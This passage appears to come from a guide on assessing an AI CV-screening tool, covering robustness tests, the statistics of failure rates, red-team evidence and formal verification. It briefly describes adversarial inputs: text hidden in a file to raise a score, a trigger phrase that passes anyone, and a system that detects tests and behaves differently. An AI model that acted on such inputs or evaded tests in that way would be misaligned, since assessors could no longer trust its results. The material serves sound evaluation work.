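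Explanations can even do harm by making people trust a system too much, as research cited by Winfield and colleagues found. An assessor can test for this by asking recruiters to review a set of decisions that includes known mistakes, and giving explanations to only half the recruiters. If those with explanations catch fewer mistakes, the explanations are making human oversight worse, even if they are all true.

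## Testing robustness

To meet its robustness requirement, the screening tool must give a CV nearly the same score after irrelevant changes. A tool can meet its accuracy target on ordinary CVs and still fail this requirement, for example by misjudging a CV that a scanner has garbled. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a German assessment catalogue, therefore treats robustness as a separate risk area from reliability in standard cases.

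An assessor has to choose which changes to test, how large to make them, what must stay the same, and how many cases to try. As with thresholds, the assessor should make these choices before seeing any results.

### Which changes count

| Kind of change | Example for the screening tool |
|---|---|
| Noise | A file converter merges two columns of text |
| Typing errors | A candidate writes "managment" |
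| Paraphrase | "Led a team of six" becomes "Was in charge of six staff" |
| New population | Nurses apply through a tool that the vendor developed on engineers' CVs |
| Deliberate attack | A candidate hides text in the file to raise the score |

The first three leave the candidate's qualifications unchanged. A new population is different, because the tool may never have been meant for it. ISO (2025), in a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany. Adding background noise tests the recogniser within its intended domain. Testing it on Austrian German goes outside that domain, but is still useful to an Austrian considering buying the system.

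Software can generate far more changes to a text than a robustness test needs. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that can rewrite a text in legal or childlike language, or translate it into another language and back. For the screening tool, the best way to choose which changes to test is to look at how real applications differ. Few candidates write in childlike language, but they do use different templates, writing assistants and file formats.

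### How large a change, and what must stay the same

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested three families of models at typing-error rates of 0%, 10%, 40% and 70%. Performance fell as the rate rose, though the Qwen models hardly changed at 10% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Performance fell more on reasoning tasks. An assessor of the screening tool could count the errors in a few hundred real applications and test up to the highest rate found, since testing at 70% would show where the tool breaks down but not how it treats candidates.

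A change must also preserve the meaning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a change to a test question if it neither alters the right answer nor removes information needed to find it. For a CV, this means the facts relevant to the job must stay the same. Replacing "helped to run the department" with "ran the department" breaks this rule because it gives the candidate more responsibility.

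The draft standard separates two kinds of expected behaviour. *Stability* means the output doesn't change, and *sensitivity* means it changes only within set limits. An assessor might require stability for the decision to pass or reject a candidate, but allow the score to change by up to two points out of 100.

These comparisons have a practical advantage over measuring error rates because the assessor does not need to know which candidates were qualified. The assessor compares how the tool treats two versions of the same CV, so past recruiters' prejudices do not affect the benchmark. But a tool that gave every candidate 50 points would be perfectly stable, so the assessor also has to test whether it makes good decisions.

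### How many cases to try

The 3/*n* rule from the chatbot test applies here too, and a short calculation explains it. Suppose the tool fails on a share *p* of cases. The chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Three hundred tests without a failure therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. A tool that fails once in 200 cases would still pass all 300 tests 22% of the time.

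If some tests fail, the assessor needs more of them to support the same claim:

| Failures observed | Tests needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Allowing no failures keeps the number of tests low but can reject good tools. A tool that fails in 0.5% of cases is well within the 1% limit, yet it has a 78% chance of failing at least one of 300 tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends planning for the risks of both passing a bad system and rejecting a good one. With about 1,950 tests and up to 12 permitted failures, the same tool would pass about 80% of the time, and a tool at the 1% limit would still pass less than 5% of the time.

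The number of test runs needed also depends on how much confidence the assessor wants. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers agents trained by trial and error, calculates that 45 episodes without a failure support a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, and that 95% confidence requires 59. An episode, which is one complete run of a task, is the right unit for an agent because an early mistake can affect every later step.

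According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), showing that a system meets a failure limit of one in a billion, like the one for airliners, takes about three billion runs without a failure. For this reason, some developers try to prove that a system behaves correctly for every input in a region.

The tests must also be independent, and robustness tests often aren't. An assessor who rewords 30 CVs ten times each has 300 test cases, but a tool that copes with one version of a CV will probably cope with the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by

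1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of versions per CV and ρ measures how strongly their results go together, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.1, the 300 tests are worth about 158, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.9%. If all ten versions always pass or fail together, the tests are worth only 30, and the bound is about 10%. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate and recommends a statistical model of the dependence where it matters.

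A report should state what counts as one test. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts rather than individual responses. Readers could therefore estimate how many prompts were risky, but not how often a user would receive a harmful response.

### When the bound does not apply

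The 3/*n* bound holds only if the test cases are sampled from the same distribution as the cases in use. Suppose the tool fails on 10% of scanned CVs and never on others. If scanned CVs make up 1% of the test cases, the expected failure rate in the test is 0.1%, and 300 tests will probably produce no failures. If 20% of an employer's candidates send scans, the failure rate in use is 2%, twice the 1% bound calculated from 300 tests without a failure.

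Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. A good result on these prompts therefore doesn't show how often a system will fail for ordinary users. The comparison is weak evidence about attacks, because the real queries came from ordinary use.

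The bound does not apply when an adversary searches for failures. Suppose a certain phrase makes the tool pass anyone, and one CV in ten million contains it by chance. Random tests will almost certainly miss it. But once a candidate finds it and posts it online, a thousand others may use it the next week. Systems have appeared better protected when tested with fixed sets of attacks than when testers adapted to the systems' responses.

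Kaur points out that a campaign of a hundred attempts, each building on the last, counts as one trial rather than a hundred. A failed campaign is stronger evidence that a system is acceptable if the testers are good at telling weak systems from acceptable ones. For example, if they would break into a hypothetical 90% of weak systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with a weak one. If they would also break into 85% of acceptable systems, it is only 1.5 times as likely. An assessor can estimate the testers' success rate on weak systems by having them attack a version of the system with a known weakness. If they don't find it, their failure against the real version is little evidence that the system is acceptable.

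### Rewording the same CV

Suppose the assessor takes 400 real applications, rewords each one without changing its facts, and runs both versions through the tool. The decision flips for 28 candidates, or 7%. The standard error is

√(0.07 × 0.93 / 400) ≈ 0.013,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.5% to 9.5%. If the specification allows flips for up to 10% of candidates, the tool passes, because the whole interval is below the limit. If it allows 5%, the tool has not shown that it meets the limit, although its true rate could still be slightly below 5%.

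Some of these flips may be random, so the assessor should also run the unchanged CVs twice. If 3% of decisions flip between those two runs, rewording accounts for only about four of the seven percentage points. The other three are still a problem for candidates, since their results depend partly on luck.

The direction of the flips matters too. If 20 of the 28 candidates went from a pass to a rejection and eight went the other way, the rewording probably hurt candidates overall, since a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The assessor could then check whether the lower-scoring style is more common among certain candidates, such as people writing in a second language.

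The number of flips also depends on the cut-off. Most flips involve candidates who score close to it, so an employer who sets the cut-off where many candidates have similar scores will see more flips than one who sets it near the top. The report should also give the change in scores, which doesn't depend on the cut-off.

With several rewordings per CV, the simple formula makes the interval too narrow because it ignores the similarity between versions of the same CV. One solution is to draw 400 CVs at random from the sample, allowing repeats and keeping all versions of each CV together, and recalculate the flip rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the flip rates gives the corrected interval.

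### Recent measurements

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports an experiment very close to the running example. The researchers invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each CV: an original in bullet points, a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the kind of damage file conversion causes. Small open-weight language models scored each CV separately. The researchers then compared pairs of candidates and checked whether changing the presentation altered which one scored higher.

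Changing the presentation altered the outcome of 28.5% to 45.6% of 1,000 comparisons, depending on the model. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78% of pairs, but 29.6% of its comparisons changed with the presentation. Some changes corrected a mistake, and some pairs consisted of equally competent candidates, for whom a small change in score can easily reverse the order. These rates of change are still far too high for a tool that decides who gets an interview.

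Two simple keyword-matching programs gave a different result in only 4% and 5% of comparisons when the CVs were rewritten, partly because the new versions kept many of the keywords. But the programs identified the stronger candidate less than half the time. An assessor who measured only stability would have preferred them to every language model in the study.

Larger models do better on a related test. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave models two CVs with the same qualifications but different wording and signs of race and gender. The right response was to choose neither. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose neither in 99% of cases, GPT-5 in 98% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 95%, compared with 18% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5's rate fell to 84% for nursing jobs, so a good result for one occupation may not carry over to another.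 The test is easier than Chen and Xiao's in one respect, because a model that sees both CVs together can notice that they match, while a screening tool usually scores each candidate alone.

Romanou and colleagues tested robustness outside hiring by altering questions from eight standard benchmarks and giving them to two leading models of 2025 and several open-weight models. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of these models across six multiple-choice benchmarks.

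| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters before and after the question | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Each figure is for the most damaging change in its group, so the typical loss was smaller. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. Even so, typing errors and similar changes clearly affected some of the best models available at the time.

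An assessor can't reliably infer the screening tool's robustness from the size of the model behind it. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) found that smaller models generally scored poorly on robustness and safety, but *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear relation between size and robustness to altered questions. Its results varied with both the model and the set of questions.

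Average accuracy can also hide instability. A model may answer 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after rewording, but not the same 80 each time. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that rewording lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points, although it also turned some wrong answers into right ones. To measure this instability, Romanou and colleagues separated the variation in results between questions, which reflects difficulty, from the variation between versions of the same question. For some models, differences between versions accounted for up to half of the total variation. They ran each version only once, so some of that variation may be randomness that would occur even without rewording.

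### What the standards offer

Two IEEE standards cover robustness testing for particular kinds of AI system. IEEE 3129 provides test specifications for image-recognition services, with indicators for both common corruptions and deliberate attacks (IEEE, 2023). IEEE 3168, its counterpart for language, is more relevant to the CV-screening tool. It defines test cases, robustness metrics and how to calculate them (IEEE, 2024). Its examples of common corruptions are characters or words accidentally deleted, added or repeated. An assessor of the tool would also need to test changes in layout and paraphrased text.

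The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural networks in general. The first part (ISO, 2021) gives an overview of existing methods, and the second (ISO, 2023) covers mathematical proof. The third part, on statistical tests, is the draft with the German speech recogniser. ISO members finished voting on it in April 2026, and ISO still lists it as under development.

The draft would require a company to define the system's intended domain, identify the changes it should withstand, and set and justify a threshold before the assessment. The company would have to test changes separately where possible and in meaningful combinations, because a tool may handle a scanned CV and a paraphrased CV but fail on one that is both. After release, the company would have to repeat the tests regularly on data that represent current use.

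The draft gives no values for the thresholds and no minimum number of tests. This is understandable in a standard that covers everything from heart monitors to speech recognition, but it leaves the most disputed decisions to the company. The draft also counts a system as robust if its *measured* failure rate is below the threshold. Under a literal reading, a company with a 1% threshold could pass by running 20 tests with no failures, although the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 14%. An assessor should instead compare this upper bound with the threshold.

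European standards bodies are writing a standard to support the AI Act's requirements. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts, explains that the standard should help providers of high-risk systems obtain a presumption of conformity, which means that providers who follow the standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The part on robustness, DIN's *prEN 18229-2* (2026), is still a draft. Its title also includes accuracy, but DIN lists a separate accuracy project that began in August 2026, so the division between the parts may still change.

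### How robustness tests go wrong

A model may have seen the test items in training. The usual sign is that it does worse on new items of the same difficulty. A drop after rewording is a weaker sign, because the model may have memorised the original wording or may be confused by the rewording. To tell these apart, the assessor can write new items and reword those too. If rewording lowers scores much more on the old items than on the new ones, memorisation is the likelier explanation. Castleman and colleagues avoided most of this problem by generating new CVs from current job advertisements.

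A vendor can also train a tool on the kinds of change in a published test. The tool will then do well on those changes and badly on others that are no harder for a human reader. An assessor can detect this by keeping a few kinds of change secret and testing the tool on them.

Unrealistic changes can make a test too hard or too easy. If recruiters who read both versions of a CV disagree about the candidate's experience, the rewording changed the facts, and the tool was right to change its score. Chen and Xiao's automatic check rejected five of their 510 CVs. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge samples of every kind of change and three experts label the riskiest ones. They found that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

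A test that is too easy is harder to notice than one that is too hard. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may be easier for other models because they standardise the language. Invented CVs may also be too tidy. When Castleman and colleagues switched to real CVs from an online forum, the rate at which models chose the better candidate fell by an average of nine percentage points. An assessor should therefore include some real applications, even if most of those in the test are invented.

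Finally, the tested version may differ from the product, and even small differences in setup can change the results. Chen and Xiao ran three models with plain prompts and with the chat format their developers intended. The chat format reduced Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate from 35.7% to 29.6%, but raised Gemma 2 2B's from 36.3% to 45.6%. The draft ISO standard recommends new tests when a company changes the numerical precision of a network to suit different hardware.

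To check for such differences, the assessor can submit the same hundred applications to the test copy and, through an employer's account, to the live product. If the scores differ more than they do between two runs of the test copy, the results for the test copy may not apply to the product. Matching scores are good evidence that the two versions are the same, unless the system can detect a test and behave differently during it.

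## Proving robustness and rule-following

No matter how many CVs an assessor tests, the screening tool might still fail on another. A mathematical proof can rule out such failures for a stated set of inputs by showing that the tool meets a requirement on every input in the set, including those nobody has tried. This is most valuable against an adversary, who will look for inputs the testers missed.

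RBC Borealis' *Machine Learning Certification*, an introduction from a bank's research institute, presents the result of such a proof as a sentence with three blanks: the model has a certain property, up to a certain threshold, over a certain range of inputs. A common choice of property is *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to one particular input do not change the decision. If *f*(*x*) is the decision on an input *x*, written as a list of numbers, then *f* is locally robust at *x* with radius ε if

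*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ whose numbers each differ from those of *x* by at most ε.

A proof of this covers only the surroundings of one CV, so the next candidate's CV needs its own proof.

### Interval bounds by hand

Suppose a miniature version of the screening tool turns each CV into two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and computes

score = relu(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.5 relu(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − 0.3.

The function relu, a standard part of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The tool passes candidates with positive scores. A CV at (0.6, 0.2) scores 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the candidate passes.

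Converting the file to another format might shift both numbers slightly. *Interval bound propagation* calculates, one step at a time, the lowest and highest values each quantity can take after such a shift.

| Quantity | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| *x*₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.8 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
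| Lower bound on the score | 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |

With a radius of 0.1, the score cannot fall below 0.2. This proves that every CV in the region passes, although the region contains infinitely many points.

With a radius of 0.2, the lower bound is negative, so the method can't prove robustness, even though the tool is robust there too. Neither relu receives a negative number anywhere in this region, so the score simplifies to 1.5*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ − 0.3, and its true minimum is 0.1, at (0.4, 0.4). The interval method's bound is too low because it uses the worst value of *x*₂ for each term separately, 0.4 in the first and 0 in the second, although no CV can have both values.

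### Sound and complete methods

A method is *sound* if it never proves a false property. Interval bounds are sound because each interval contains every value that the quantity can take. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states the general condition that each approximate step must contain all the true results of that step. If the approximate output then meets the requirement, so does the network.

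A method is *complete* if, given enough time, it always produces either a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds are incomplete. In the example, they prove robustness only for radii below about 0.167, although the tool is robust for any radius below 0.3. At 0.3 there is a counterexample, a CV at (0.3, 0.3) with a score of exactly zero. Between 0.167 and 0.3, an assessor using only interval bounds could not tell whether the tool was at fault or the bounds were too loose, and should record the result as undecided rather than as a failure.

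*Branch-and-bound* tightens the bounds by splitting the region and bounding each part. For the radius of 0.2, three parts are enough:

| Range of *x*₂ | Lower bound on the score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.05 |

Every part has a positive bound, so the property is true for the whole region. The choice of split matters, because halving the range of *x*₁ instead would still leave one half with a bound of −0.1.

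The leading tools also carry formulas in *x*₁ and *x*₂ through the network instead of just intervals, which in this example would immediately give the true minimum of 0.1. Their main difficulty is a relu whose input could be positive or negative within the region. A tool can treat the two cases separately, but 30 such relus can produce 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. An exhaustive search can therefore take exponentially long in the worst case, as RBC Borealis notes, although the tools can shorten it in many ways.

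### Randomised smoothing

Another approach does not analyze the network's internals, so it works on much larger networks. Its standard form comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on each copy, and takes the most common decision. This new system is called the *smoothed classifier*.

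Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and *p*A the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning decision. In its simple form, the theorem guarantees that the smoothed decision stays the same for every input within a straight-line distance of

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Moving the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap. After a move of distance *d*, the winning decision's probability is at worst Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *d*/σ), which falls to one half when *d* equals *R*. With σ = 0.5 and *p*A = 0.9, *R* is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

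Nobody knows *p*A exactly, so the assessor estimates it by sampling. If 925 of 1,000 noisy copies pass, the assessor can be 99% confident that *p*A is at least 0.9. The guarantee is therefore statistical, unlike the one from interval bounds. The number of samples also limits the radius the assessor can certify. Even if all 1,000 copies passed, that radius could not exceed about 1.3 with this amount of noise.

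The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. If the vendor certifies that version but sells the original, which processes each CV once, the employer gets no guarantee. Running the smoothed version would take a lot of computation, because it processes each CV a thousand times. Noise also suits photographs better than text, because pixels are numbers and words are not. A developer can add noise to the numbers that represent words inside the model, but it is hard to work out which changes a candidate might make to a CV would fall within the certified radius.

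### What the tools can prove

The best evidence on how well exact methods work comes from an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes its rules. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores zero if it runs out of time. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than about 94% of the time. The time limits for one benchmark, or set of related problems, can total at most six hours. The 2025 competition had 16 main benchmarks and nine additional ones, and seven tools finished it. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

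The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main part (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 problems (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

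| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image recognition with VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image recognition in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, with simplified arithmetic | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

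A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every problem on the largest network, VGG-16, but only 62% of those on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The VGG-16 problems also had longer time limits, averaging 20 minutes each compared with 100 seconds for the transformer problems, and some allowed changes to only a single pixel.

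These percentages do not estimate how often a proof would succeed on an ordinary product, because the designers of several benchmarks removed the easy cases. Ladner and colleagues provide a better guide by including results for all 10,000 test images on networks trained to be easy to verify. One such network classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, the verifier could also prove that no change of up to two steps on the usual 0–255 colour scale would alter the correct answer. It ran out of time on 6.6%, even with 1,000 seconds for each image. A network trained for changes of up to eight steps classified only 57.2% of the unaltered photographs correctly and was provably robust to such changes on 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of these photographs correctly, so a vendor that wants strong proofs may have to sell a less accurate product.

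Expertise also matters. The competition included a deliberately simple tool to show what people without specialist knowledge could achieve. It solved 46% of the problems, but most of its answers were counterexamples, which are often easier to find than proofs.

### Checking the verifier

A verifier is itself a program and may contain mistakes. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, usually because another tool had refuted a supposed proof or because the tool's own counterexample was invalid or missing. The winner had one such answer and NeuralSAT had 94. SobolBox searches for violations and may report that a property is true when it finds none, a result its developer describes as unsound. An assessor who reads that a property has been "verified" therefore needs to know which method the vendor used.

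Disagreement between tools is useful evidence only on problems where some properties are false. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with the winner's 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, so its perfect score is somewhat suspect.

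An assessor can first try the verifier on problems with known answers. One benchmark in the competition uses networks built from 100 logic puzzles, half of which have a solution, so the right verdict is known in advance. Another contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. The organisers hope to eventually require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

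Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the product rounds at every step, and different hardware may round differently. In the worked example, rounding would not change the verdict if the lower bound were 0.05, but it could if the bound were 0.0000001. The assessor should ask for the margin as well as the verdict, and ask what hardware and software the product will run on.

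Assessors who need an agreed procedure can use ISO/IEC 24029-2, the part of the robustness series on formal methods. It sets out how to select, apply and manage such proofs for neural networks. It covers stability, sensitivity and *reachability*, meaning whether a system that acts over many steps can end up in a state it should avoid. The standard is a methodology, so someone still has to decide which inputs and states matter.

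### Attempts to certify language models

One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a small network meant to recognise when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human, so that the chatbot can disclose that it is an AI. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers generated rewordings of each question and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. The property to prove is that the network classifies every point in the box as the same kind of question. A second network does the equivalent for medical queries.

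Two tools settled all 1,080 problems, finding the property true for 418 boxes and false for 662. The failures may not matter in practice, because a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs are also limited, since a user may find a wording that falls outside the box, and a chatbot that recognises the question could still lie in reply. The assessor would therefore still need to ask the chatbot directly, in many wordings, as in the test of Article 50.

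The network in that benchmark has about 4,000 parameters. VGG-16, the largest in the competition, has 138 million, and Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has nearly 3,000 times as many as VGG-16. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) write that existing formal verification techniques do not readily apply to language models, because the range of inputs and outputs is so large and the models generate text one piece at a time, with some randomness.

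In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They let every number in the model's representation of the input text change by a tiny amount, and tried to certify that an attention head, a component that draws information from other parts of the text, would still give most weight to the same token (a word or part of a word). They succeeded in over 40% of cases in the model's second layer. This result covers one step inside the model, so it does not guarantee that the model's output stays the same. By their own calibration, even a change of 0.002 is only about 7% of the way to the nearest other token, so a region of that size contains no text other than the original. Results beyond the first layer also depend partly on an error estimate from sampling, so they are weaker than a strict proof.

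Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use regions that contain other texts. For each word, they take the smallest region that includes all its synonyms, which avoids listing every combination. A 30-word sentence with three synonyms for each word would have 4³⁰ versions, more than a billion billion. Verifiers cannot yet carry such a region through an entire model, so Ladner and Althoff worked on one layer at a time. They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases. Better verifiers could not prove robustness in those cases, because the model is not robust.

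*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds* offers a more modest guarantee, for a single fixed prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. Suppose an assessor has found two harmful replies to a prompt, with probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.0003. The total probability of a harmful reply must then be at least 0.0007. That proves the chatbot breaks a limit of 0.0005, provided everyone agrees that the two replies are harmful. The method cannot prove that a chatbot meets a limit, because there may be harmful replies that nobody has found. Nazeri and colleagues rely on random samples for an upper bound, as in ordinary statistical testing.

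*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes relating kinds of transformer to simpler mathematical machines whose abilities and limits are already well understood, to try to get around the size problem. For now, an assessor of a product built on a large language model should expect to test the model and use formal proofs only for the smaller components around it.

### Proving that a program follows its rules

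Those smaller components often include explicit rules, and proofs about rules are much easier. *Model checking* takes a description of a system's possible states and steps and checks every sequence of steps it allows against a stated property. If the property is false, the checker returns a sequence that violates it.

Model checking suits the screening tool's disclosure requirement that no candidate can submit an application before the notice appears. Suppose the notice is on the second page of the form, and the tool emails candidates a link to any draft they have saved. If the link opens the last page, a candidate who saved the draft on the first page can submit it without seeing the notice. Testers who always fill in the form from beginning to end would miss this. A model checker would find it if the description of the system included the link.

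Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe model checking of systems that reason about ethics. In one case, a person walks towards a hazard and a robot must decide whether and where to intercept them. A planner suggests possible actions, and a separate program, the governor, ranks them by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying orders second and protecting the robot itself third. Under each law, either action in a pair could be better, or the two could be equal. Three actions make three pairs, so the three laws give nine comparisons and at most 3⁹, or 19,683, combinations of results. The checker covered the possibilities and proved, for example, that the governor chose an action that endangered the robot only when every alternative broke a higher law.

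In another case, an uncrewed aircraft must make an emergency landing. Its policy ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. It may have up to four landing sites to choose from: a field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty road and an empty field. The researchers checked every combination of these sites and confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available.

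The proof depends on correct information about the options. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes this type of agent, which chooses among plans that a planning system has labelled with the ethical principles they affect. If the aircraft's camera misses the people in a field, the planner will label the field as empty. The aircraft may then land on them while following its policy perfectly. An assessor has to test the camera separately, which involves all the difficulties of testing neural networks.

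### Which ethical properties to prove

It is hard to prove that a system always does the right thing, because people disagree about what that is. Dennis and Fisher illustrate this with trolley problems, in which someone must choose whether to let a runaway trolley kill five people or divert it so that it kills one. Small changes to the story alter people's answers, and many versions have no agreed solution. One response is to write down the system's values and have the affected people approve them. On this view, a system that implements the approved rules is correct by construction and needs no further proof.

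Their counterexample is a smart home that would not evacuate people during a fire at night. The house could switch on the lights and tell people to leave. Its rules assigned −1 to having the lights on, because they use electricity, and +10 to people being safe. It followed the *principle of double effect*, an idea from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One condition of the principle is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. People needed light to find their way out, so using electricity was a means to their safety. The principle therefore forbade the plan, even though its total value was +9.

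Dennis and Fisher had intended the house to evacuate and had not noticed the problem. They argue that many people asked to approve the rules would also have missed it. In an earlier paper, they and their colleagues could not agree on a solution. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a result of having the lights on, rather than as a step towards the escape. Changing the diagram of causes in this way would reverse the decision even though the house and the principle stayed the same, so anyone who approves such a system has to approve the diagram as well as the values.

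The example also separates two kinds of property that they recommend proving. The first is that the program correctly applies its ethical theory, usually by always choosing the least bad option according to that theory. The second is that it makes the right choice in specified scenarios, such as always attempting an evacuation when there is a fire, by day or night. The smart home would satisfy the first property but not the second, and a failed attempt to prove the second can reveal that the rules themselves are wrong.

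Scenario properties avoid the dilemmas, since someone has to know the right answer before a checker can look for it. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an earlier proposal to compare a machine's choices with those of an ethicist, but ethicists disagree too. Dennis and Fisher do not claim to have a complete list of properties and ask other researchers to help develop one. This gap is less serious for certification than for a general theory of machine ethics, because a certifier needs requirements that people have already agreed on, and "evacuate when there is a fire" is a much better candidate than an answer to the trolley problem.

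Other researchers have tried to express broader ethical requirements in logic. *Formal Raising* (2026) reports that Priya and Rao combined the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition with a logic of time, and used it to specify and verify fairness and explainability. A rule in such a logic might require the screening tool to eventually send an explanation whenever it rejects a candidate. A model checker could prove that the software that sends the messages follows this rule. The proof would hold even if the explanations were invented, because the rule requires only that one is sent.

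### When the proof is right and the specification is wrong

These proofs establish only that a system meets its specification. A tool that marks down people who took time off to care for a relative could be proven robust to changes in CV layout, and it would still mark them down whatever layout they used. Errors can also enter when the original requirement is translated into a specification. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was not yet possible to move from written standards to formal specifications that tools could check, so a person has to make the translation, and the verifier cannot detect mistakes in it.

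The range of inputs can also be too narrow to matter. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether an indoor robot's vision software still recognises an object after the camera moves. In 2026, the leading tools proved this in 93 of 100 cases. But the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, and rolling over the edge of a carpet would move the camera much further. RBC Borealis lists choosing the specification among the field's open problems, along with explaining to the people affected what a given threshold means in practice.

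An assessor can measure how much ordinary variation a proof covers. The robustness test in the previous section produced 400 pairs of original and reworded CVs. If the vendor has proved robustness within a region around each original, the assessor can convert the reworded versions into the numbers the tool uses and count how many lie inside those regions. If 12 do, the proofs cover 3% of the rewordings, and the other 388 pairs still need the ordinary test.

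## Getting the access and the evidence an assessment needs

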